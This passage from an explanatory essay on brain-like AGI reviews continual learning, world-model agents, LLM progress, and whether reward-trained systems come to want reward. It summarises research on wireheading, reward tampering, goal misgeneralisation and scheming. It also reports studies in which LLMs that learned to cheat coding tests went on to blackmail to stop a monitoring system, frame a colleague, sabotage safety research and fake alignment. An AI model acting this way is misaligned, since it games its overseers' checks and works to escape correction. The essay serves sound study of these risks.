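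The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally gives a few of the least useful ones new random weights. This restores some of the variety of random units that a new network can build on. With this change, the network's accuracy stopped declining. The team found a similar loss in a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking as the floor became more or less slippery, and the same remedy helped.

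Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The 2024 experiments don't show that, because they tested whether the network could learn the next pair of pictures, not whether it remembered the earlier ones. Resetting a unit also erases whatever it had stored.

Some researchers go further and try to do without stored experience. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) describes "streaming" RL, in which an agent learns from each moment as it happens and then discards the data. Most RL programs instead save their experiences and practise on them repeatedly. Streaming used to work badly, but it improved a great deal in 2024 after researchers scaled the signals and set the initial weights more carefully. A brain-like system may not need to discard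 its data, because brains also practise on stored experience when the hippocampus replays recent events while an animal rests.

LLM developers have mostly avoided the problem of continual learning by giving models information to consult, like notes. An LLM can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels. A model can also look things up in an external database. But a new employee with excellent notes still differs from someone who has done the job for a year. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* describes a Google DeepMind analysis that still lists continual learning among the weaknesses of current models.

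### Agents that plan with a learned model

Model-based RL has made steadier progress. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2020, learned a model of each game instead of starting with the rules, as AlphaZero had. It uses three learned functions:

s₀ = h(what the program has observed)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

In MuZero, the function h turns the board or screen into an internal state, s₀. Given a state and a possible action a, g predicts the reward and the next state. For each state, f suggests promising actions, p, and estimates the value, v. Together, these functions let MuZero simulate many series of moves and compare them before choosing its move. It predicts only what matters for reward and planning, not what the screen will look like.

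MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. It needed 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A year later, Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that beat the average score of human testers after the equivalent of two hours of play. Dreamer, a program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2025), learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. It practises on situations it predicts, and was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples to copy.

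Games give clear rewards and allow unlimited attempts. For robots, LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns an abstract summary of each scene and predicts the next summary. As Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) explains, such a system can ignore unpredictable details, such as how leaves will flutter.

TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports results from Meta's version, V-JEPA 2. It learned first from over a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of recordings of robots. In two unfamiliar laboratories, it completed 65 to 80 per cent of the tasks that involved picking up and putting down objects. The much larger share of video fits Byrnes's model, in which prediction supplies most of the knowledge. But the tasks were short, the laboratories were controlled, and a four-year-old can do much more after 16,000 waking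 hours.

Longer tasks remain difficult. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a JEPA that learns a world model and a policy together, so the policy can generate actions for the world model to test. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on tasks with many steps.

People also learn by asking what would have happened if they had acted differently. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku that adds this ability to a world model. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 kilometres north, but an unknown current also carries it 2 kilometres east. The model can infer the current from the difference, then work out that the boat would have gone 12 kilometres if it had headed east. The researchers prove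 that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. In four physics simulators, their method raised the share of variation the model could account for from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. An agent that could do this would be better at telling a bad decision from bad luck, and so at judging which of its plans deserved credit. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

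Researchers can also search for learning rules automatically. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues (2025) used a second network to determine how game-playing agents changed after each experience. They adjusted this network so that the agents it trained earned more reward. On the 57 Atari games, the resulting rule beat every human-designed rule, including MuZero's, with a typical score about 14 times a human tester's. It also did well on games not used in the search. The search resembles the way evolution tuned the brain's learning rules, and its success suggests that engineers might find a rule as good as the brain's without understanding the brain. However, the researchers still had to supply the rewards, and the second network itself learned by backpropagation.

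### The objection that intelligence needs a body

V-JEPA 2 learned mostly by watching, and some people doubt that watching is enough. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around inside a striped drum while pulling another in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to use its eyes to guide its movements, but the passenger didn't stretch out its paws as it approached a surface, and didn't avoid a steep drop.

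Byrnes partly agrees. He expects an AGI to need actions of some kind, but thinks these could be as simple as calling up a particular passage in a book. His example is Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. Nolan could see and hear, and he typed with a pointer on his head. His case shows how little movement a person needs, but it doesn't show that a mind needs no contact with the world. If more of the body turns out to matter, Byrnes's answer is still to give the AGI a virtual or real body, plus code that plays the part of hormones.

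An AI with a virtual body could learn only from what its virtual world contains. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator, and they call training on synthetic data a big mistake. Robots avoid this problem but learn in real time. MuZero needed ten years of play for one Atari game. A single robot would take ten years to gather that much experience, though a thousand robots sharing theirs could do it in a few days. The objection is therefore more a reason to expect brain-like AGI to be slower and more expensive than a reason to think it impossible.

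### What the new companies have shown

Investors have put large sums into alternatives to LLMs. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April at a valuation of 5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Oh, who led the search for learning rules, is its new head of reinforcement learning. It has also arranged to use Nvidia's latest chips through Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Its founders have an outstanding record, but they earned it at DeepMind, mostly with games, and Ineffable itself has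 so far announced only hires, funding and computing power.

Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, is newer. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported its launch in July and said the work was in its earliest stages. The founders want an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". His plan, *The Oak Architecture*, is a form of model-based RL in which every part learns continually. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns, and the agent keeps inventing new concepts and setting itself tasks based on them. The plasticity experiments support one part of this design, but nobody has demonstrated all of it working together.

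LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs. Tech Times reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, and that in June it had about a dozen staff and no product. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, citing TechCrunch, quotes AMI Labs co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying that the company is still researching and building. The JEPA papers give LeCun's approach more published evidence than the other two companies' plans have, though Meta produced the main robot results.

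Each company is working on something the brain seems to do. Ineffable emphasises reward, Oak Lab emphasises learning that never stops, and AMI emphasises prediction. None has published a system that combines all three at the level of a capable animal.

### The case that LLMs will get there anyway

Progress with LLMs has been much faster. Supporters explain this with Sutton's own bitter lesson, that general methods with more computing power beat careful design. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* credits scale for everything from GPT-2's first coherent sentences to GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. This explanation gives too little credit to reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train LLMs to reason through difficult problems. But the role of reinforcement learning strengthens the case for LLMs,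 because they can learn by trial and error after starting with most of what people have written down, while an agent that began with random behaviour would have to rediscover all of it.

Silver sees human knowledge as a limit. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. Byrnes thinks their reliance on imitation keeps LLMs from working things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies have done. He says even billions of today's LLMs, over thousands of years, couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained it. This may be true, but an LLM without any language in its training data is untrained, so the example is little evidence of what trained LLMs can or can't discover.

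Recent AI results in mathematics are harder for him to explain. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. If a good share of the new results hold up, LLMs with enough reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation in at least one field. Sutton objects that generative AI can't judge its own output and so can't make real discoveries. A proof checker can judge the output in mathematics, but many other kinds of work have nothing comparable.

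ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what critics say LLMs lack. Its unfamiliar puzzle games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best LLM scored 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's latest model had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's weights didn't change while it played. Good notes were apparently enough for it to learn a new game, which weakens the argument that continual learning requires a brain-like design. However, the games are short, and notes may work less well for skills that take months to acquire.

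### Founding a company unaided

In January 2026 Byrnes offered a test for AGI, asking readers to imagine an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it over several years to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human intervention. He wrote that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this. They could do some parts of the job, but people had to keep assigning tasks and bringing the project back on course.

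METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks LLMs can handle by how long a skilled person would take to do them. GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

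If founding a company takes 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's full-time work, the length of task that LLMs can complete would have to grow from 16 hours by a factor of 625, which is a little over nine doublings. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives the recent doubling time as roughly four months. At that rate, nine doublings would take about three years, until 2029. At the doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would take until 2031. These dates are only extrapolations. METR's figures are for tasks that LLMs complete half the time, and those tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, neither of which someone running a company has.

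Evidence from real work is less impressive. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days, though people still chose what to study. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. In July, Peter Kirgis and others gave LLM agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

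Byrnes's claim still holds for the whole task of running a company for years without help, which none of these systems has come close to doing. But his description of LLMs as able to do only narrow pieces of it looks dated after less than a year. The work they can do unaided has grown from hours towards days, and people increasingly choose goals and judge results rather than assign each step.

### Possible, necessary and first

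There is a strong case that brain-like AGI is possible. Brains exist, the likely computing power is affordable, and programs already use prediction errors, world models and planning. No system yet combines them and keeps learning for years from a modest amount of data. Nobody knows whether building such a system requires one discovery or many.

The claim that AGI requires brain-like learning has weakened during 2026. Silver, Sutton and LeCun all say that LLMs alone won't be enough, but they disagree about what is missing, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly an apparent limit can disappear. The distinction between LLMs and brain-like systems may also become less clear. Developers already train LLMs with rewards, and if they added continual learning and a world model, the result might count as brain-like by Byrnes's definition.

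In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes also discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. He gives a date only when pressed. In January 2026 he said he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051, but added that it might come sooner or later than that. Both dates extrapolated from METR's trend fall at or before the start of his range. If that trend holds, LLMs should reach AGI first, but Byrnes expects them to stall before they can manage years-long projects.

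Even if LLMs come first, they could bring brain-like AGI closer. Mediafax describes a Google DeepMind analysis in which one route to superintelligence is AI systems that improve the architectures and training methods of their successors. A program has already found a better learning rule than people had designed, and if LLM agents become able to do months of research unaided, they could look for the others.

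## Whether a system trained by reward comes to want reward

Premise 5 of Byrnes's argument is that a brain-like AI's goals would come from its reward function and its experience. This could mean that the AI would want reward itself and treat everything else as a way to get it. It could also mean that the AI would learn from reward to want other things, as Byrnes learned from sugar and fat to want a Swedish cake.

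Suppose a robot collects litter in a park. Each time something drops into its bin, a sensor detects it and a program writes a reward of 1 into the robot's memory. After months of training, the robot is good at its job, but it could have come to want any of at least four things. It could want the reward signal. It could want something that causes the signal, such as a clean park. It could want something that merely coincided with reward, so if most of the litter in training was drinks cans, it might want to put shiny objects in its bin. Or its wants could depend on where it is, as shard theory would suggest, so that it wants clean grass on the lawn and shiny objects near the café.

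In training, all four robots would collect cans and earn about the same reward. They would behave differently when something changed:

| What the robot wants | The sensor breaks | A visitor leaves a silver watch on the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | It stops collecting litter | It bins the watch, because the sensor would count it |
| A clean park | It carries on | It leaves the watch |
| Shiny objects in its bin | It carries on collecting cans | It bins the watch |
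| Clean grass on the lawn, shiny objects near the café | It carries on | It leaves the watch, but would take one from a café table |

A robot that wants reward signals would write them into its own memory if it found out how. Researchers call this wireheading, which means seeking the reward signal itself instead of the things it was meant to indicate.

Wireheading is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while damaging or bypassing the intended objective. A robot that tips out its bin and collects the same cans again is reward hacking, but its only goal may be to put cans in bins, and it may have no knowledge of the reward signal. The survey lists goal misgeneralisation as a closely related idea, but this can occur even when nothing is wrong with the reward. The agent has learned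 a goal that matched the reward in training but no longer matches it in new situations, like the robot that bins the watch because it is shiny.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not in general the "optimization target" of the RL agents it trains, so textbooks are wrong to treat it as an agent's goal. Reward changes an agent, but the agent need not aim for reward or even know that it exists.

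Turner was mainly discussing model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of these, each weight θ in the agent's network changes after an action by

Δθ = α × G × (d log π / dθ)

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, G is the return that followed, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the robot sees a can, and a single weight determines how likely it is to turn towards it, with π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the last term in the formula is also 0.5. With a return of 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, θ rises to 0.2, and the next time the robot sees a can the probability is 0.55. The return only affects the size and direction of the change. The network doesn't have to receive it as an input or predict it.

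While the robot picks up a can, its network processes information about cans, grass and bins, so reward mostly strengthens computations about those things. It would also strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot had any. Turner asks why an agent early in training would think about reward, any more than it would act to be near walls of a certain colour.

Later the robot might learn how its reward works and consider writing a high number into its memory. Turner thinks the robot would judge this plan by what it already wants. Tampering would train it to tamper more and collect less litter, so a robot that wanted a clean park would have a reason to leave its memory alone.

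Some RL algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner argues that these proofs don't guarantee wireheading, even if wireheading gives the highest return, because they assume the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon wreck itself, for example by driving into a pond. Keeping the policies that earn the most reward doesn't have to produce policies that aim at reward either, although some argue that it must, because it also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly want other things.

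Turner accepts that a system trained by reward could come to want it. He thinks some people value pleasure for its own sake, and that capable RL agents may have weaker, secondary wants for reward. He also accepts that an agent that stumbled on its reward button early in training would learn to press it again. In 2025 he added that he hadn't considered how LLMs learn. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they could think about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning might strengthen those thoughts. He now says experiments have to settle the question.

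### Planners that understand their own reward

Turner's argument is less secure for an agent that uses a world model to predict reward and then plans to maximize it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that such an agent may conclude that its trainers wanted the reward itself to be sent. They add that "no observation can refute that" conclusion.

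The park robot's past rewards may have depended on litter or on what the program writes into its memory. Every reward in training fits both explanations, so the robot can't learn from training which is right. Suppose it gives the second explanation a probability of 10 per cent. Collecting litter brings 10 rewards a day on either explanation, while tampering would bring 1,000 if the second is right and nothing if the first is. The expected reward from tampering is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is more than the 10 from collecting litter, so the robot should try it. If it does, it will receive the 1,000, which confirms the second explanation.

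This follows only if the robot's planning already aims at whatever the reward turns out to be, and Turner denies that training normally produces such a robot. He accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, would take control of its reward. But AIXI maximises reward by definition, and Turner doesn't think real learners become more like it as they improve.

Whether a planner has a reason to tamper also depends on what it predicts. One robot might predict the numbers that will appear in its memory and choose the plan with the highest total. Another might predict what the park will look like and score that prediction with its current reward function. Only the first would have a reason to tamper, because the second would predict that tampering leaves the park full of litter. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study which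 designs give an agent an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process.

MuZero is a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. It predicts rewards, but it learned to do so from positions in games. It has no model of the computer it runs on, so it can't plan to change its reward there. A more general AI would need to understand computers, including its own, and could then make such plans.

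### Which thoughts get the credit

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could come to want reward but wouldn't necessarily. It would first need a concept of reward in its world model, and credit assignment would then have to make that concept attractive. Byrnes's rough rule is that credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives.

The order of learning matters because of blocking. If the thought of putting litter in the bin already predicts the reward when the robot first learns about the signal, the idea of the signal gains no value, even though it predicts the reward equally well. Byrnes therefore expects the first good predictor to keep its credit.

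A system that thinks about reward from the start could turn out very differently. Suppose an AI does ten different jobs, always thinking "this will score well" as it works. Each reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the AI predicts reward by adding the values of its two active thoughts, one about the job and one about scoring. After the AI has done each job once, the thought about scoring has a value of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while each thought about a job has a value of at most 0.1. If the AI keeps repeating the jobs, the thought about scoring ends up at about 0.91 and each of the others at about 0.09. Turner also allows that training on many tasks could favour thoughts about reward in this way.

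In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that continued learning would bring a brain-like AI's wants ever closer to the reward function, including any mistakes in it. For example, if the robot's sensor counts pebbles as litter, the robot will tend to start wanting pebbles. Byrnes treats wireheading as an extreme case of this tendency.

An AI could resist coming to want reward because of what it already wants. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". He also imagines a man making progress on a nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man would refuse because he wants the project to succeed. An AI would have more options than a person for preventing such changes, because it might be able to edit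 its own learning rate. But Byrnes doesn't think every intelligent agent would protect its wants, since people often welcome changes in what they want and call them growing wiser.

An AI might also deceive itself instead of changing its wants. For example, the robot could cover its camera with a picture of a clean park. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that an agent would reject this because it judges the plan before carrying it out. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't protect it from a villain by making himself believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon. A reader commented that people deceive themselves all the time. Self-deception seems common when it happens gradually and nobody has to approve the whole plan at once.

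### Levers, drugs and people who decline them

James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In later versions, some rats pressed for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed. This is strong evidence that direct stimulation can train a want powerful enough to make an animal neglect the things reward evolved to signal, such as food.

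The rats' lever-pressing is weaker evidence that animals trained by reward want the signal all along. The rats did not know what the wire did, and they pressed persistently only after they had felt its effects. They may have come to want the lever, the sensation or something else. On Berridge's account, stimulation could also make the lever hard to resist without giving the rats much pleasure. Their behaviour fits Turner's case of the agent that stumbles on its reward button.

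People can understand a brain-stimulation device and still lose control over their use of it. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had a brain electrode for chronic pain and found that it also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day and neglected her family and hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. She still wanted other things, but those wants no longer reliably determined what she did.

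Byrnes adds that an AI that wanted to wirehead could be more dangerous than a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. An AI that could plan would foresee that people might stop it and repair the fault, so it would have a reason to take control of its surroundings first.

Addictive drugs affect many of the same reward circuits, but most people who try them don't become addicted. In an American national survey that James Anthony and colleagues analysed in 1994, about 17 per cent of people who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it. Surroundings matter too. In the 1970s, Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or other opiates in Vietnam, and found that about one in twenty became addicted again within a year of coming home. This is what one would expect if some wants depend on context.

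Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He believes it would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it. In his model, this is because his Thought Assessors, the learned circuits that evaluate his thoughts, learn mainly from first-hand experience. People become addicted to cocaine after using it, not after reading about it. An agent that simply pursued the greatest reward it could foresee would seek out cocaine once it had read about the effects.

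Even so, refusing cocaine doesn't prove that someone isn't maximising reward. Drugs can lead to illness, debt and prison, so a patient reward maximiser might refuse them too. A better test would be the harmless machine Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, which gives a person any experience they like. Most people say they would refuse to enter it. But when Felipe De Brigard told people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, about half of those given one version of the question chose to stay. People may therefore refuse to enter partly because they prefer the life they already have.

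The human evidence counts against the claim that any intelligent learner trained by reward must want reward above all else. It also counts against the claim that wanting reward is a minor risk, because direct experience can create that desire in people who didn't have it. Byrnes concludes that nearly all people have a weak drive to wirehead, in the form of a wish to feel good, and that very few have one strong enough to override all their other desires. He treats feeling good as a stand-in for reward, which is reasonable but hard to check, since the brain's reward signals are not feelings.

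### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers can control an artificial agent's training much more precisely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

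An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so its success rate alone can be misleading. In a separate experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference.

More varied training made agents much more likely to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found this effect when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

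Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned other mistaken goals in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a third maze, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their rewards. They had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although keys had been useful only for opening chests.

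These experiments show that an agent can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward, even when the reward function is correct. They can't show whether an agent with a better understanding would want the reward signal itself, because none of these agents had a way to find out that the signal existed.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals agents would learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve learned to find one object, and 96 learned to find one object and then another. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes for each pair.

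The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them.

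To explain this, the researchers modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that learns to find a red cross ends up valuing red at 2 and crosses at 2. If it then learns to find a black cross, the cross shape already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 to crosses and 1 to black. The agent now values crosses at 3, red at 2 and black at 1, which gives a black cross a total of 4 and a red cross 5. Given a choice, it would pick the red cross, its old goal, about 73 per cent of the time, even though its latest training was on the black one.

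The agent keeps its early want for red, and because it already wants crosses, it develops a weaker want for black, much as in blocking. The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. The researchers used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one run for each agent, and all the tasks were simple mazes. A brain-like AI would have far more ways than these agents to represent what it was doing.

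### Models that learn to cheat

LLMs do know about rewards, and they can look for dishonest ways to get them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged AI safety research, and pretended to have the goals their trainers wanted.

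Jose and Stastny repeated the central finding with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by making its program quit before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the program. Its instructions contained hints about both tricks. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated nearly all the time by the end.

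The researchers then looked for misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system to monitor it. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. They also used 101 simulated conversations to test for other kinds of bad behaviour. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

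Framing a colleague had never earned the model a reward, so this result doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. It seems more likely that the training strengthened a general disposition that the model associated with cheating. Another version of the experiment supports this. The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere was close to that of models that had never cheated. Both versions rewarded the same tricks, so what the model learned depended on how it understood what it was doing.

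However, changing the model's stated opinion of cheating in advance did not have this effect. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards it approved of cheating in interviews, even when the questioner argued against it. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's stated opinion of an action is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

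These results come from one model and one set of tasks. Another team repeated the work with different models and found no measurable benefit from telling them cheating was acceptable. The finding may also depend on human text, in which cheating and other misconduct often go together. A brain-like AI that learned mostly from its own experience might not learn that association, so it could cheat without becoming worse in other ways, or become worse in ways that human text wouldn't suggest.

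Agents outside such experiments have also taken an interest in scoring. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand how their work was scored, though some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

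### Different motives for the same behaviour

An agent that studies its scorer may want a high score, or it may have learned that studying scorers helps it complete tasks. The behavioural selection model, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2025, starts from this ambiguity. It treats an AI's mind as a collection of patterns of thought that influence its actions. Patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions in training are more likely to remain and influence the AI after release.

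*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something close to it, such as having influence after release. "Schemers" have a different long-term goal, and seek reward in training because it will put them in a position to achieve that goal. "Kludges" are collections of narrower wants that happened to earn reward. The litter robot might be a fitness-seeker if it wanted reward signals, or a schemer if it collected litter only so that its owners would let it out of the park. It might be a kludge if it wanted shiny objects, clean grass and a beep from the sensor.

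All three would collect the same litter in training. If they earned exactly the same reward, training would not favour one over another, and the result would depend on which patterns the robot started with and which were easiest to learn. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right. Turner explains how reward could produce a kludge, and Cohen and colleagues describe how a fitness-seeker would behave if training produced one.

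Moving a few coins in CoinRun helped because agents that ran to the end started to lose reward. In the same way, training the robot with many kinds of litter would discourage it from wanting shiny objects. But in the model, more training can't make the robot prefer a clean park to the reward signal, because both wants earn the same reward when the sensor works, and wanting the signal earns more when the sensor makes a mistake. If the sensor counts pebbles as litter, a robot that wants reward will fill its bin with them, while a robot that wants a clean park will leave them on the path. So if the reward is often wrong and the agent is clever enough to notice, training favours agents that care about the reward or about whatever the faulty sensor detects.

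The follow-up post concedes that the model leaves out some important influences. An AI may think about its own motives and change them, which the post says might be the main cause of what AIs want. AIs with better memories that communicate with one another might also develop something like a culture, and culture has changed many human motives since evolution shaped the human reward function. Both processes could continue long after an AI's release. A brain-like AI would also keep learning from reward, so even the wants it still had at the end of training might later change.

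## What a brain-like AI would want by default

The litter-collecting robot might come to want reward signals, a clean park or shiny objects, but none of these involves concern for the people in the park. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to lack this concern too, with far worse results. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that, without new technical ideas, artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its aims, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this because he thinks concern for people depends on particular rewards that the makers of AGI will leave out, not because he thinks intelligence is cruel by nature.

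### Three groups of drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the innate drives that programmers could give an AGI into three groups.

| Drives | Examples | Does Byrnes expect them by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Essential drives, which any general intelligence needs | Perhaps curiosity, and attention to people, language and technology | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, but also hunger, disgust and fear of spiders | No |
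| Invented drives, which no animal has | Increasing a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | Yes |

Byrnes isn't sure which drives are essential. Curiosity is his best candidate because a learner that knows nothing needs a reason to explore. He thinks programmers could switch off the curiosity drive later. An AGI that already understood the world and wanted a better solar cell would still look for new information because it would have learned that information helps.

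Byrnes's forecast is mainly about what researchers will do. He expects them to include the essential drives because the AI won't work without them, and to add invented drives because these are the obvious way to get a particular job done. For example, almost any machine-learning researcher asked to build an AI that increases a bank balance would write a reward function that reads the balance. This would work well until the AI became clever enough to borrow heavily or hack the bank's website. Sympathy is harder to add because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces it, and an AI can do impressive things without it. Byrnes therefore expects most researchers to ignore it until they already have an AGI.

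Byrnes's argument applies even if companies try to make their AI considerate. They have a commercial reason to do so, and they already put effort into the character of their chatbots. But one of his invented drives is to do whatever a human supervisor wants, and he says nobody knows how to write that as a reward function.

### Competence without concern

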